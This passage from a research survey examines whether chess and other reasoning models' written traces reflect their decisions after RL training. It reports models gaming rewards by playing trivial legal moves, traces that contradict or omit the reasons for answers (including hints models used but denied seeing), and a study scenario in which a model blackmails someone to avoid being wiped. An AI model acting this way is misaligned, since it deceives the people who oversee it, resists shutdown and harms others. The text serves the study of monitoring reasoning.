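The Best Move model was somewhat better than the Best Line model at coming up with a move, and about as good at choosing among five moves. The third model played as well as the Best Move model and kept most of its reasoning grade, so strong play didn't require reasoning that was disconnected from the chosen move.

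### A trace that scored 1 out of 10

Dionisopoulos and colleagues print one of the Best Move model's post-RL traces, which got the lowest possible grade for faithfulness. The trace begins with a mention of translating moves into UCI notation. It then lists moving the king to f2 as a possible safe move, followed by a note that king moves need care. It ends with the idea that activating the rooks could be an option, but includes no specific rook move. The model's answer is `b2b3`, which appears nowhere in the trace.

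The trace hardly argues for any move, whether `b2b3` or another. It doesn't explain why the model chose `b2b3`, but a reader can at least see that the explanation is missing. If the model had settled on `b2b3` in the same way and then written a smooth argument for it, the judge would probably have given it a high grade. Detecting that kind of unfaithfulness requires changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes, which the next section covers.

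The grades also don't measure whether claims are true. Qwen2.5 scored 6.3 before any chess training, higher than any of the models trained from it, although only 12% of the moves in its traces were legal. On blind samples, the judge's faithfulness grades matched human grades imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.68 for one author and 0.43 for another. That seems good enough to detect a large fall in an average over 400 traces, but not to settle a dispute about a single trace.

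### One good score can hide a bad model

Dionisopoulos and colleagues counted hallucinations by having Llama 4 Maverick extract the moves and pieces mentioned in each trace, then checking them against the board with a chess program. RL reduced the share of false references in all three large runs, although no reward depended on it. They present this as a side effect of rewarding correct answers, which is plausible because a model that makes fewer mistakes about the board will also choose better moves.

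But a model can also make fewer false claims by sticking to safe ones. In one of the smaller runs, the SFT examples were analyses by Llama 4 Maverick, and RL used only the task of playing a move:

| | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a legal move | 34% | 82% |
| Average rank of its legal moves | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Trivial moves | 4% | 55% |
| Share of moves in the trace that are legal | 33% | 76% |
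| Judged reasoning quality | 4.6 | 4.4 |

Trivial moves are pawn moves at the edge of the board and small shuffles of a king or rook. They are usually legal but rarely good. Random legal moves have an average rank of 0.5, so after RL this model's legal moves were hardly better than random.

The reward explains why this happened. If an illegal move earns nothing and a legal move earns its rank, the average reward doubled, from 0.34 × 0.63 ≈ 0.21 to 0.82 × 0.52 ≈ 0.43. Someone who looked only at how many moves were legal, or only at the hallucinations, would have called the run a success. The judged quality of the reasoning barely changed, so checking it would not have revealed the problem either.

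*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a similar case. After RL, the share of a chess model's moves that were legal rose from 38% to 52%, and its false announcements of checkmate fell from 28 to zero. The model found Stockfish's top move 9% of the time before RL and 10% after. The paper describes the gain as more legal moves and fewer made-up claims, not stronger chess.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues also counted reasoning strategies, including self-correction, tree search and those that Gandhi and colleagues had studied in Countdown. After RL, the stronger models used some strategies more and others less. The only clear pattern was that the weaker models, which were more prone to trivial moves, used almost all of them less. An increase in any one strategy would therefore not have reliably indicated which model had learned to play.

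### What the early traces predicted

The traces carried some useful information before RL. When Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared each SFT checkpoint with the model it became after RL, three measures predicted the final model's performance: the checkpoint's scores on the chess tasks, the share of legal moves in its traces, and its judged reasoning quality. A researcher could therefore use the traces to decide which checkpoint to put through an expensive RL run.

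The evidence that judged quality after SFT predicts final performance is fairly weak. The paper covers only twelve trained models. The three large runs had the highest grades after SFT and the best final results, but they also had at least four times as much SFT data as the others and twice as many RL questions. Among the nine smaller runs, the correlation between judged quality and final performance is close to zero, but it rises to about 0.7 without the run that learned to play trivial moves.

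The share of legal moves in the traces correlates more strongly, at about 0.7 across all nine smaller runs. These correlations use the paper's published results, weight the four tasks equally, and score illegal moves as zero. They are rough because there are so few runs, but they suggest that checking the facts in an early trace may be more informative than grading the quality of its reasoning.

### Why would the reasoning and the move come apart?

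Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the Best Move model had a strong hidden ability to choose moves but a weak ability to reason about them in words, so it may have been trying to rationalise a move it had "already decided". They think training on lines teaches a model how positions develop and what they are worth, which it can then use in its written reasoning.

The first part fits the way the model learned, because SFT had trained it to go straight from a board to a move. Its hidden knowledge of the board also seems to have grown during RL. On simple factual questions about positions, which RL didn't reward, its score rose from 39.5% to 71.1%. (Some of that could be better instruction-following, since a version of the model with less SFT on the same kind of mixture got zero on two types of question for failing to follow instructions.)

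However, a weak ability to reason in words can't be the full explanation, because the Best Move model's traces were graded as highly as the Best Line model's before RL. Either its moves improved more than its reasoning did, or RL made its reasoning worse. An easy test would be to have the final model choose moves without writing a trace. If it played equally well, the trace would be contributing little to its choice of moves.

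A simpler explanation is also possible. The reward depends on the answer, so nothing in RL requires the answer to follow from the trace. In one of two examples in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO on multiple-choice mathematics correctly derives an expression for the percentage of members who support a bill, then picks the letter of a different option. GRPO had rewarded correct letters whether the model reasoned its way to them or guessed. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports the same kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer in multiple-choice questions with images. Neither case involves training on bare chess moves, so the problem can arise without that sort of SFT.

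This explanation doesn't account for why the Best Line model stayed consistent. The evidence that training on lines of play keeps the reasoning consistent with the move is mixed. In the smaller runs, the grade fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with Best Line data and from 4.7 to 3.1 with Best Line data plus the other material. It also fell from 4.4 to 2.3 in a run whose SFT data described a search in words, including several lines and their evaluations. Of the runs that relied on Best Line data, only the two large ones kept their grade, so a model may need a lot of this data before it helps. The grade also barely fell in the small run that learned to play trivial moves, so lines weren't necessary for a stable grade.

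### Lines in the trace did not prevent contradictions

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two other models to test something close to the explanation about lines. They first trained each model on 10,000 traces that analysed the engine's top three moves. Each trace gave a likely continuation and the player's chance of winning for each move, and ended with the move that had the highest chance as the best one. They then trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, using a reward that didn't depend on the analysis.

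Because the traces had a fixed format, a program could check them without an LLM judge:

| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 21% → 53% | 22% → 54% |
| Chosen move has the highest claimed chance of winning | 96% → 72% | 98% → 31% |
| Average error in the claimed chance, in percentage points | 31 → 45 | 35 → 73 |
| Overlap with the engine's line | 0.32 → 0.18 | 0.34 → 0.33 |

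The second model more than doubled its accuracy, but almost 70% of its choices came to contradict its own probability estimates. Those estimates were off by an average of 73 points. Always answering 50% would give an error of at most 50 points, which suggests that the model had stopped estimating the chance in any meaningful way. Qwen3-8B also analysed fewer distinct moves per position, down from 2.20 to 1.65. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that it was repeating its preferred move instead of comparing options.

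So including lines and evaluations in the SFT traces doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays coherent. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A trace can name the move the model then plays, and so satisfy a judge looking for agreement, even if it gives another move a better evaluation. The studies also used different amounts and kinds of SFT data.

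The same thing happened on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. GRPO raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 45% to 76%, but the share of answers that matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82% to 62%. The share of arithmetic steps that were correct rose slightly, from 64% to 66%, so RL didn't make every part of the text worse.

During RL, the move-only models of Shen and colleagues more often played the best of the moves they had considered, so the link between their written reasoning and chosen move became stronger. In their SFT data, the answer always came from the search in the trace. That format may make the answer less likely to depart from the reasoning, but the models were also much smaller and learned chess from scratch.

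Even a trace that agrees with the chosen move may describe the board incorrectly. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) prints traces from a model that had learned tic-tac-toe through RL. In one, the model recommends a square and predicts that the opponent will have to block in the centre, which is already occupied. The paper notes that the move is optimal, but the board has only two empty squares, and they are equally good whichever side is to move, so either would have been optimal. In a second example, the trace lists two Os and one empty square, but the board has one O and six empty squares.

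### Does RL usually make the trace matter less?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined traces before and after RL on 40 tasks, mostly logic, algorithms and mathematics. They measured how much the model's answer changed when they cut the trace short. They also checked whether a second model, given the trace with the answer removed, reached the same conclusion with and without the question.

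In Qwen2.5-3B, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17, so RL had no consistent effect across tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without its trace, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended up low, the copy without reasoning did about as well or slightly better. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned scored 18 points higher on average. This supports the idea that RL can improve a model's ability to find the answer without the trace, leaving the trace with little or no effect on the answer. The same may have happened to the Best Move model.

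The starting checkpoint mattered here too. Traces that affected the answer before RL tended to do so afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. On eight tasks where both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues added a little SFT on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without teaching the final answers. With 64 examples, the first measure reached about 0.4 by the end of RL, compared with 0.05 without SFT. Final accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets. Practice at reasoning that leads to an answer seems to help, and the Best Move data doesn't provide it because it contains only moves.

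Models can also lose the link between reasoning and answer when they reason in hidden states instead of text. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2026) describes a model whose accuracy rose from 73% to 91% during one part of training, while the share of its correct answers that changed appropriately with the problem fell from 70% to 28%.

### Admitting to a hint

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) examines another kind of faithfulness. The researchers added hints to questions and checked whether the traces mentioned the hints that models used. A trace can fail this test and still agree fully with its answer, for example if it derives the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

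*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that models' disclosure of the hints they used improved at first during RL with rewards for correct answers, then levelled off well short of complete. *TRACE* (2026) found that models trained with RL revealed the hints they had used only in a minority of cases. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models do. These findings are compatible, because "more often" may still be less than half the time. The 2025 paper compares finished models, which differ in more than their RL.

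Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small reasoning models over 800 steps of GRPO. At each checkpoint, another model read the traces and tried to detect the influence of hints. The score was

$$\text{sensitivity}\times\text{specificity}$$

where sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the reader catches, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly clears. A reader who always suspects a hint scores zero, as does one who never does.

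Most of the improvement came early, and its size depended on the training data:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The table probably exaggerates the contrast between early and later gains. Xiong and colleagues took the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps and measured later gains from that peak. Picking the best of several noisy scores makes the early gain look larger and the later one smaller.

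Task performance and the detectability of hints didn't reliably improve together, and in some combinations of model and subject they moved in opposite directions. Harder training problems and a higher length limit reduced the gains. When answering, the higher-scoring checkpoints attended more to the prompt, which contains the hint, but not to their traces. A model could therefore disclose hints more often without relying more on its written reasoning, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge.

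### Would a second run give the same result?

*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with any comparison based on a single run. It started from SFT checkpoints that already reported their own failures, then applied GRPO with a reward only for solving the task. Across repeated runs of the same training, the share of failures that the models admitted varied much more than the share of problems they solved. This happened with two small models on Countdown, and with one of them on a shortest-path task. Since the reward does not depend on whether a model admits failure, chance may determine whether that behavior survives training.

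The same could apply to agreement between reasoning and moves, which the reward also ignores. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report one run per data mixture, all from a single base model. Their finding about best moves looks fairly robust, because judged quality fell to between 2.1 and 2.4 in all three runs trained mainly on best-move data. Two large runs support their finding that training on lines preserves the quality of the reasoning, but quality fell in two smaller runs, so this finding most needs repeating.

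## How can one test whether a written explanation carries the decision?

Faithfulness requires more than agreement between the trace and the move. If the prompt alone makes `e1e8` almost certain, the trace may contain a clear argument for `e1e8` that did not influence the choice.

The same problem affects the finding that RL made small chess models more likely to play the best candidate move in their traces. A model that already favours a move may also be more likely to list it. Shen and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment that changed the text of the traces directly. When they corrected the opponent's replies, the score went up.

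### Recovering the move from its explanation

A weaker but easier test is to check whether the explanation contains enough information to identify the move. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) ran this test on 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, chose a move for each puzzle and explained it in three ways: briefly, as a calculation, and as a lesson. A program masked explicit mentions of moves. A second model, the decoder, then received the position and the masked explanation and had to name the move GPT-4.1-mini had chosen.

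These are the shares of moves that each decoder recovered on its first guess, with the range across the three styles:

| Decoder | Move GPT-4.1-mini chose | Correct move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38–40% | 6–9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7–8% | 1–3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6–10% | 1–2% |

Parfenova concludes that the explanations communicate the model's own move much better than the correct one. This is true but almost inevitable, since GPT-4.1-mini found the correct move in only 7–10% of the puzzles. Even an explanation that communicated its move perfectly would have led the decoder to the correct move only about that often, so the low figures in the last column mostly reflect weak play.

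The 38–40% is harder to interpret. When GPT-4.1-mini decodes its own explanations, it may pick the same move simply because it has the same preferences about the position. A board-only control would measure this, but Parfenova ran the controls only with the other two decoders, on 50 of the puzzles:

| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
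| Explanation only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Board and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Board and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanation adds at most a few points to the board alone, and the difference could be chance. Both decoders did well when the text named the move, so they understood the task. (Fewer than half of their replies in the masked conditions contained a usable move, and the rest counted as failures. Among the usable replies, the masked explanation still added only a little.)

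The explanations may still have contained real reasoning. Much of a good chess explanation consists of moves and squares, so the mask removes reasoning along with the giveaways. It also misses some giveaways. In a check of 60 explanations, 57% still contained clues such as a mention of promotion, which in a pawn ending points to a pawn move. A stricter mask that removed these clues gave almost the same recovery rates.

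Parfenova also looked at motifs, which are familiar chess themes such as a passed pawn or an active rook. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its move 55% of the time when the explanation named an expected motif and 26% when it didn't. The moves were correct 14% and 11% of the time, respectively. In rook endings, explanations that named an expected motif had higher recovery (52% against 40%) but fewer correct moves (9% against 14%). Naming an expected motif may therefore help a reader identify the model's plan, but it is a poor sign that the plan works. After Parfenova adjusted for the type of ending, the difficulty and other features, the link between motifs and recovery could have been due to chance.

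Another experiment measured how an explanation affects a model that reads it. Qwen2.5-32B scored every legal move in 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation. With the board alone, the correct move was among its top three in 42% of the puzzles in the brief condition and 40% in the calculation condition. With an explanation from a different puzzle, those figures fell to 26% and 22%. The extra length probably wasn't the cause, because the masked explanation of the right puzzle didn't produce a similar drop.

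A model can therefore respond to reasoning that has nothing to do with the position. This complicates every test that alters a trace, because a bad trace may make a model miss a move it would have found without any trace.

High recoverability, well above what the decoder achieves from the board alone, would show that an explanation is specific to its move, but not that it produced the move, since a good explanation written after the move was chosen is just as specific. Comparing recoverability across training requires the board-only control at every checkpoint, because a strong decoder can guess good moves more easily than bad ones, so recoverability could rise simply because the play improved.

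### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

Researchers have to change a written explanation to find out whether it affects the decision. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard ways of doing this, which are still in use. For example, *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them to reasoning in different languages.

Suppose a trace for the rook position from the first section notes that the king on g8 has no free square, then that Black's rook can't block the check, and concludes with `e1e8`. The main edits and their possible results are:

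| Edit | If the move changes | If the move stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short and ask for a move | The missing part affected the choice | The choice was settled by then, or the model didn't need the trace |
| Insert an error, such as "the king can escape to f8", and let the model continue | The model was using the text | The model ignored the text, noticed the error, or had other grounds for the move |
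| Reword the trace | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording lost some content | The wording carried no hidden information, though the model may be ignoring the text altogether |

If the move stays the same after the trace is cut or an error is inserted, that is evidence against the trace being faithful. Rewording a faithful trace, however, should leave the move unchanged.

Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each trace after every sentence, and separately replaced single sentences with mistaken versions. This table shows four of the eight sets. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut or corrupted the trace:

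| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after an error | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its traces in algebra but hardly at all in easy science, so faithfulness on one task is weak evidence of faithfulness on another. On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but barely improved the score, which shows that a trace can influence a decision without making it better.

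Inserted errors changed more answers than cuts did on all eight sets. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers resampled the rest of the trace after inserting an error. If a model plays one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, two samples will differ 48% of the time even with no edit. A fair control would resample from the same point without the error.

Rewording the traces left accuracy nearly unchanged, which is evidence against the model hiding useful information in its choice of words. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave no benefit over having no trace, so the extra computation from a longer text didn't explain the gains from the traces. Both results are for a 2023 model that hadn't gone through RL for reasoning, and they may not hold for later models.

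Smaller models tended to rely on their traces more. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. Models also relied on their traces less when addition problems were easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a model relies less on its reasoning when it can already answer confidently.

This matters for comparisons across training. If RL makes a position easy for a model, cutting the trace will change the move less often, even if the model still depends on its traces in harder positions. Researchers should therefore compare checkpoints both on a shared set of positions and on positions chosen to be about equally hard for each checkpoint without a trace. Yu and colleagues found that this measure fell on 19 of 40 tasks, which may be partly because the tasks became easier for the model.

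The tests are better suited to measuring averages across many traces than to judging single ones. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapted them to individual traces. It counted the reasoning after a step as unfaithful if replacing all of that reasoning with filler didn't change the answer. That seems too harsh, since the model may have reached its conclusion at that step and spent the rest of the trace checking it.

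### Planting a hint

The hint test from the previous section changes the prompt and leaves the trace alone. In chess, the hint could be "a grandmaster recommends `h2h3`". The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues' summary, the models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases from later work in which models wrote that they saw no hints while using one.

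A trace that mentions the hint passes the test, but the rest of its argument may still be wrong or irrelevant. A trace that leaves the hint out is incomplete but can still affect the answer, although readers often conclude that it played no part. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) shows this in three small models. At least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with a trace that didn't mention the hint. Replacing those traces with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one.

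They then separated two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model wrote for each, and $p$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer:

$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{through the trace}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

To measure the second quantity, researchers take the trace the model produced with the hint and place it under the same question without the hint. If the answer still moves towards the hinted option, the trace has carried the hint's influence without mentioning it. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the answer moved in this way for every combination of model and question set. The balance between influence through the trace and direct influence on the answer varied, and a hint that gave the answer in the question's metadata worked mostly directly.

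*Thought Branches* did something similar with a larger model and 40 questions, adding the hinted trace to the unhinted question one sentence at a time. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint biases many small choices in an otherwise real attempt to reason. Someone looking for one false sentence in such a trace might not find one.

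Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many traces omit the hint for lack of space. As evidence, they report that one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 traces about 90% of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because a 13% chance of a mention in each trace would produce that figure. The evidence that unmentioned hints affect the answer through the trace is much stronger.

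### Resampling from a chosen sentence

Cutting a trace short can hide the importance of an early sentence. Suppose the model writes "I should look at checks first" and later finds that `e1e8` is checkmate. If a researcher cuts the trace after that first sentence and asks for a move, the model may choose a bad one, so the sentence seems useless. But the sentence may make the model much more likely to find the checkmate if it continues reasoning.

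Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model continue. For each sentence in a trace, they sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They kept the replacements that differed in meaning and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A\mid S\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(A\mid S\text{ kept})\,\right]$$

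Here $A$ is the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero if replacing the sentence makes no difference.

They tested this on 20 traces for ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences containing calculations seemed to matter most when they forced an early answer, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let the model continue. This is probably because a plan often makes the later calculation almost inevitable. The method takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations per sentence means over 14,000 rollouts per trace.

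Removing a sentence isn't always enough to test its effect, because the model may write the same thing again later. *Thought Branches* therefore resamples repeatedly until the idea no longer appears, and counts the attempts. In one scenario, a model acting as a company's assistant learns that it will be wiped and can blackmail the person responsible. Its traces sometimes include sentences about its own survival. These disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

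If removing an idea this thoroughly changes the model's answers, writing it down affected the answers on that input. If the answers stay the same, the stated reason probably wasn't needed there, though the model could still be acting on the same consideration without writing it down. Only evidence about its internal states could show whether it is.

The source of the replacement text also matters. In the blackmail scenario, sentences that researchers wrote by hand or took from another model had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects. The advantage was less clear in mathematics, where the model carried on as if nothing had happened after 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of its own. Nobody seems to have made this comparison in chess, so a chess model that ignores an inserted sentence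 may do so only because the sentence is unlike anything it would write.

### Exchanging traces between checkpoints

All these tests examine one checkpoint at a time. To test whether an improvement during training lies in the written reasoning, a researcher can swap the traces of an early and a late checkpoint and have each answer from the other's trace. If the improvement is in the text, the early checkpoint should do better than it does with its own trace, and the late checkpoint should do worse.

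Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, did exactly this, though not with chess. Their model had to predict what share of people would choose each of two gambles, such as $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO that rewarded predictions close to the real share. Then they removed the final prediction from each trace and gave the trace to the other version. These are the mean squared errors, with the typical error in percentage points in brackets:

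| | Model before RL | Model after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the trace from before RL | 0.0694 (26) | 0.0695 (26) |
| Reads the trace from after RL | 0.0212 (15) | 0.0148 (12) |

The predictions depend almost entirely on the trace. RL reduced the error by 0.0546. Giving the untrained model the trained model's trace produced 88% of that reduction, and giving the trained model the untrained model's trace eliminated all of it.

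This is much stronger evidence than a printed pair of traces, but it leaves two gaps. Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted prediction at the end but don't describe removing estimates from the reasoning itself. If a trace says that roughly 70% of people would take the gamble, the reader can copy the number, as Parfenova's decoders did with unmasked moves. The exchange also didn't test the trained model without a trace. The model might predict well without its own trace, and do worse with the old one only because the old one misled it.

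The second gap matters because a model can learn to make good decisions while the knowledge behind them stays out of its written reasoning. The researchers also used SFT to train models to give the prediction directly, and these models predicted about as well as the RL model, with an error of 0.0144 for ordinary SFT. When prompted to reason first, the SFT models wrote traces that did not help the untrained model, which had an error of 0.0785 when given them.

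In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed successive checkpoints of models that carry out household tasks, simple science experiments and software commands. They compared the action each checkpoint took after reasoning with the one it took when forced to act immediately. Both kinds of action improved during training, and the advantage of reasoning stayed about the same. The models could therefore use much of what they had learned without writing out any reasoning.

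They then replaced each checkpoint's trace with one that supported a different action. Later checkpoints more often kept the action they would have chosen from the prompt alone, after both SFT and RL. Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on the prompt. This interpretation fits the first result, but the replacement traces were chosen at random from other situations. A better model should ignore reasoning about the wrong situation, so the trend could partly reflect better judgement.

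These results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues because the tasks differ. An agent's prompt contains a long history that often makes the next action obvious, while predicting choices between gambles seems to benefit from working out their average payoffs. Liu, Wang and colleagues used mathematics and science questions with short prompts, and found that the share of questions a model answered the same way with and without reasoning did not rise during training. A chess position is also a short prompt, but a strong model may recognise a good move immediately, so it's unclear which pattern chess would follow.

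For chess, the exchange remains a proposal. It would use positions where the two checkpoints tend to choose different moves, with several traces from each. The possible results would mean roughly the following:

| Late trace given to the early checkpoint | Early trace given to the late checkpoint | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Better moves | Worse moves | The improvement is largely in the text |
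| No change | No change | Each checkpoint chooses mainly from the board |
| Better moves | No change | The late trace contains useful reasoning that the late checkpoint can do without |
| No change | Worse moves | The late checkpoint follows text more closely, or only it can use its own traces |

Each checkpoint should also play with no trace, with a fresh trace of its own, and with a trace from another position. If the late checkpoint plays equally well with no trace, the early trace did harm only as a distraction, and the first row of the table should be read that way. The fresh trace shows how much the moves vary when nothing important has changed.

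Masking is the hardest part. In the ChessArena position with the free bishop, the late trace lists `h5h4` as a capture and the early one doesn't. If the early checkpoint read the late trace and took the bishop, it might have learned of the capture from the text or just copied the recommended move. Masking every mention of the move would prevent copying, but would also delete the observation that RL seems to have taught. A compromise is to cut the late trace after its list of candidate moves, before it recommends one, and let the early checkpoint write the rest. If the early checkpoint then took the bishop much more often than after its own list, recognising the capture would be a large part of what it had lacked.

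## How reliable are people and language models as judges of reasoning?

A grader may rate a trace highly because its claims are true, it is easy to follow, it sounds confident, or the grader already knows that the answer is right. If RL makes a model's traces tidier but no more accurate, a grader who responds to tidiness will report that the reasoning has improved.

### What human readers can tell

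Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced a later one. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 easy word problems. To find the real influences, they removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model rewrite the later sentence at temperature 0. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the removed sentence as an influence.

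Eighty participants with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question listed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target sentence, and showed how the target would have begun without that influence. Participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or familiarity with reasoning traces. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right 40% of the time.

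One question helps explain the result. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that filler sentence changed the text that followed, while removing the restatement made no difference because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

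The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that people can't tell what leads a model from one sentence to the next. It is weaker evidence about whether they can tell which facts an answer depends on. Levy and colleagues didn't test whether people can spot a false claim.

Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. There were few questions per model, so some of that gap may come from the particular questions. If the readability of traces does differ this much between models, it may also differ between checkpoints.

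### Clear traces and useful traces

People's sense of what is clear is also a poor guide to what helps a model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on questions about which events in a person's life overlapped. They compared full DeepSeek-R1 traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written after the fact, and traces that a program built from the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind from 1 to 5 after reading five examples:

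| | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Training on the R1 traces worked best for three of the four models. The program-built traces, which people found clearest, and a set of deliberately incorrect traces helped least.

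This doesn't show that confusing traces are better for models, because the four kinds also differ in length and style. A model trained on R1 traces probably writes more before it answers, which could help by itself. The second row matters more for anyone grading traces. Bhambri and colleagues kept only R1 traces that reached the right answer, yet raters gave them low marks for consistency with the facts. The traces may have contained false starts, or the raters may have given low marks to what they couldn't follow.

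### Strong players as graders

Readers who know the subject are better at judging correctness separately from fluency. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024), five players with Chess.com ratings above 1500 graded 250 short comments on 50 chess moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.84 for fluency but 0.36 for correctness. Comments by people on a chess forum scored 0.62 for both.

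The players agreed moderately on correctness, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.54. They agreed less on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, with kappas between 0.18 and 0.24. A rise in graded correctness from one checkpoint to another is therefore easier to trust than a rise in graded clarity, which may depend a good deal on who the graders are.

### How a trace changes an LLM judge's verdict

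Judging hundreds of traces usually means using a language model. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked such judges whether answers were correct, first showing only the answer and then adding the trace behind it. On 500 factual questions, Qwen3-8B had answered 23% correctly. These are the error rates that follow from the paper's totals, without the trace and then with it:

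| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

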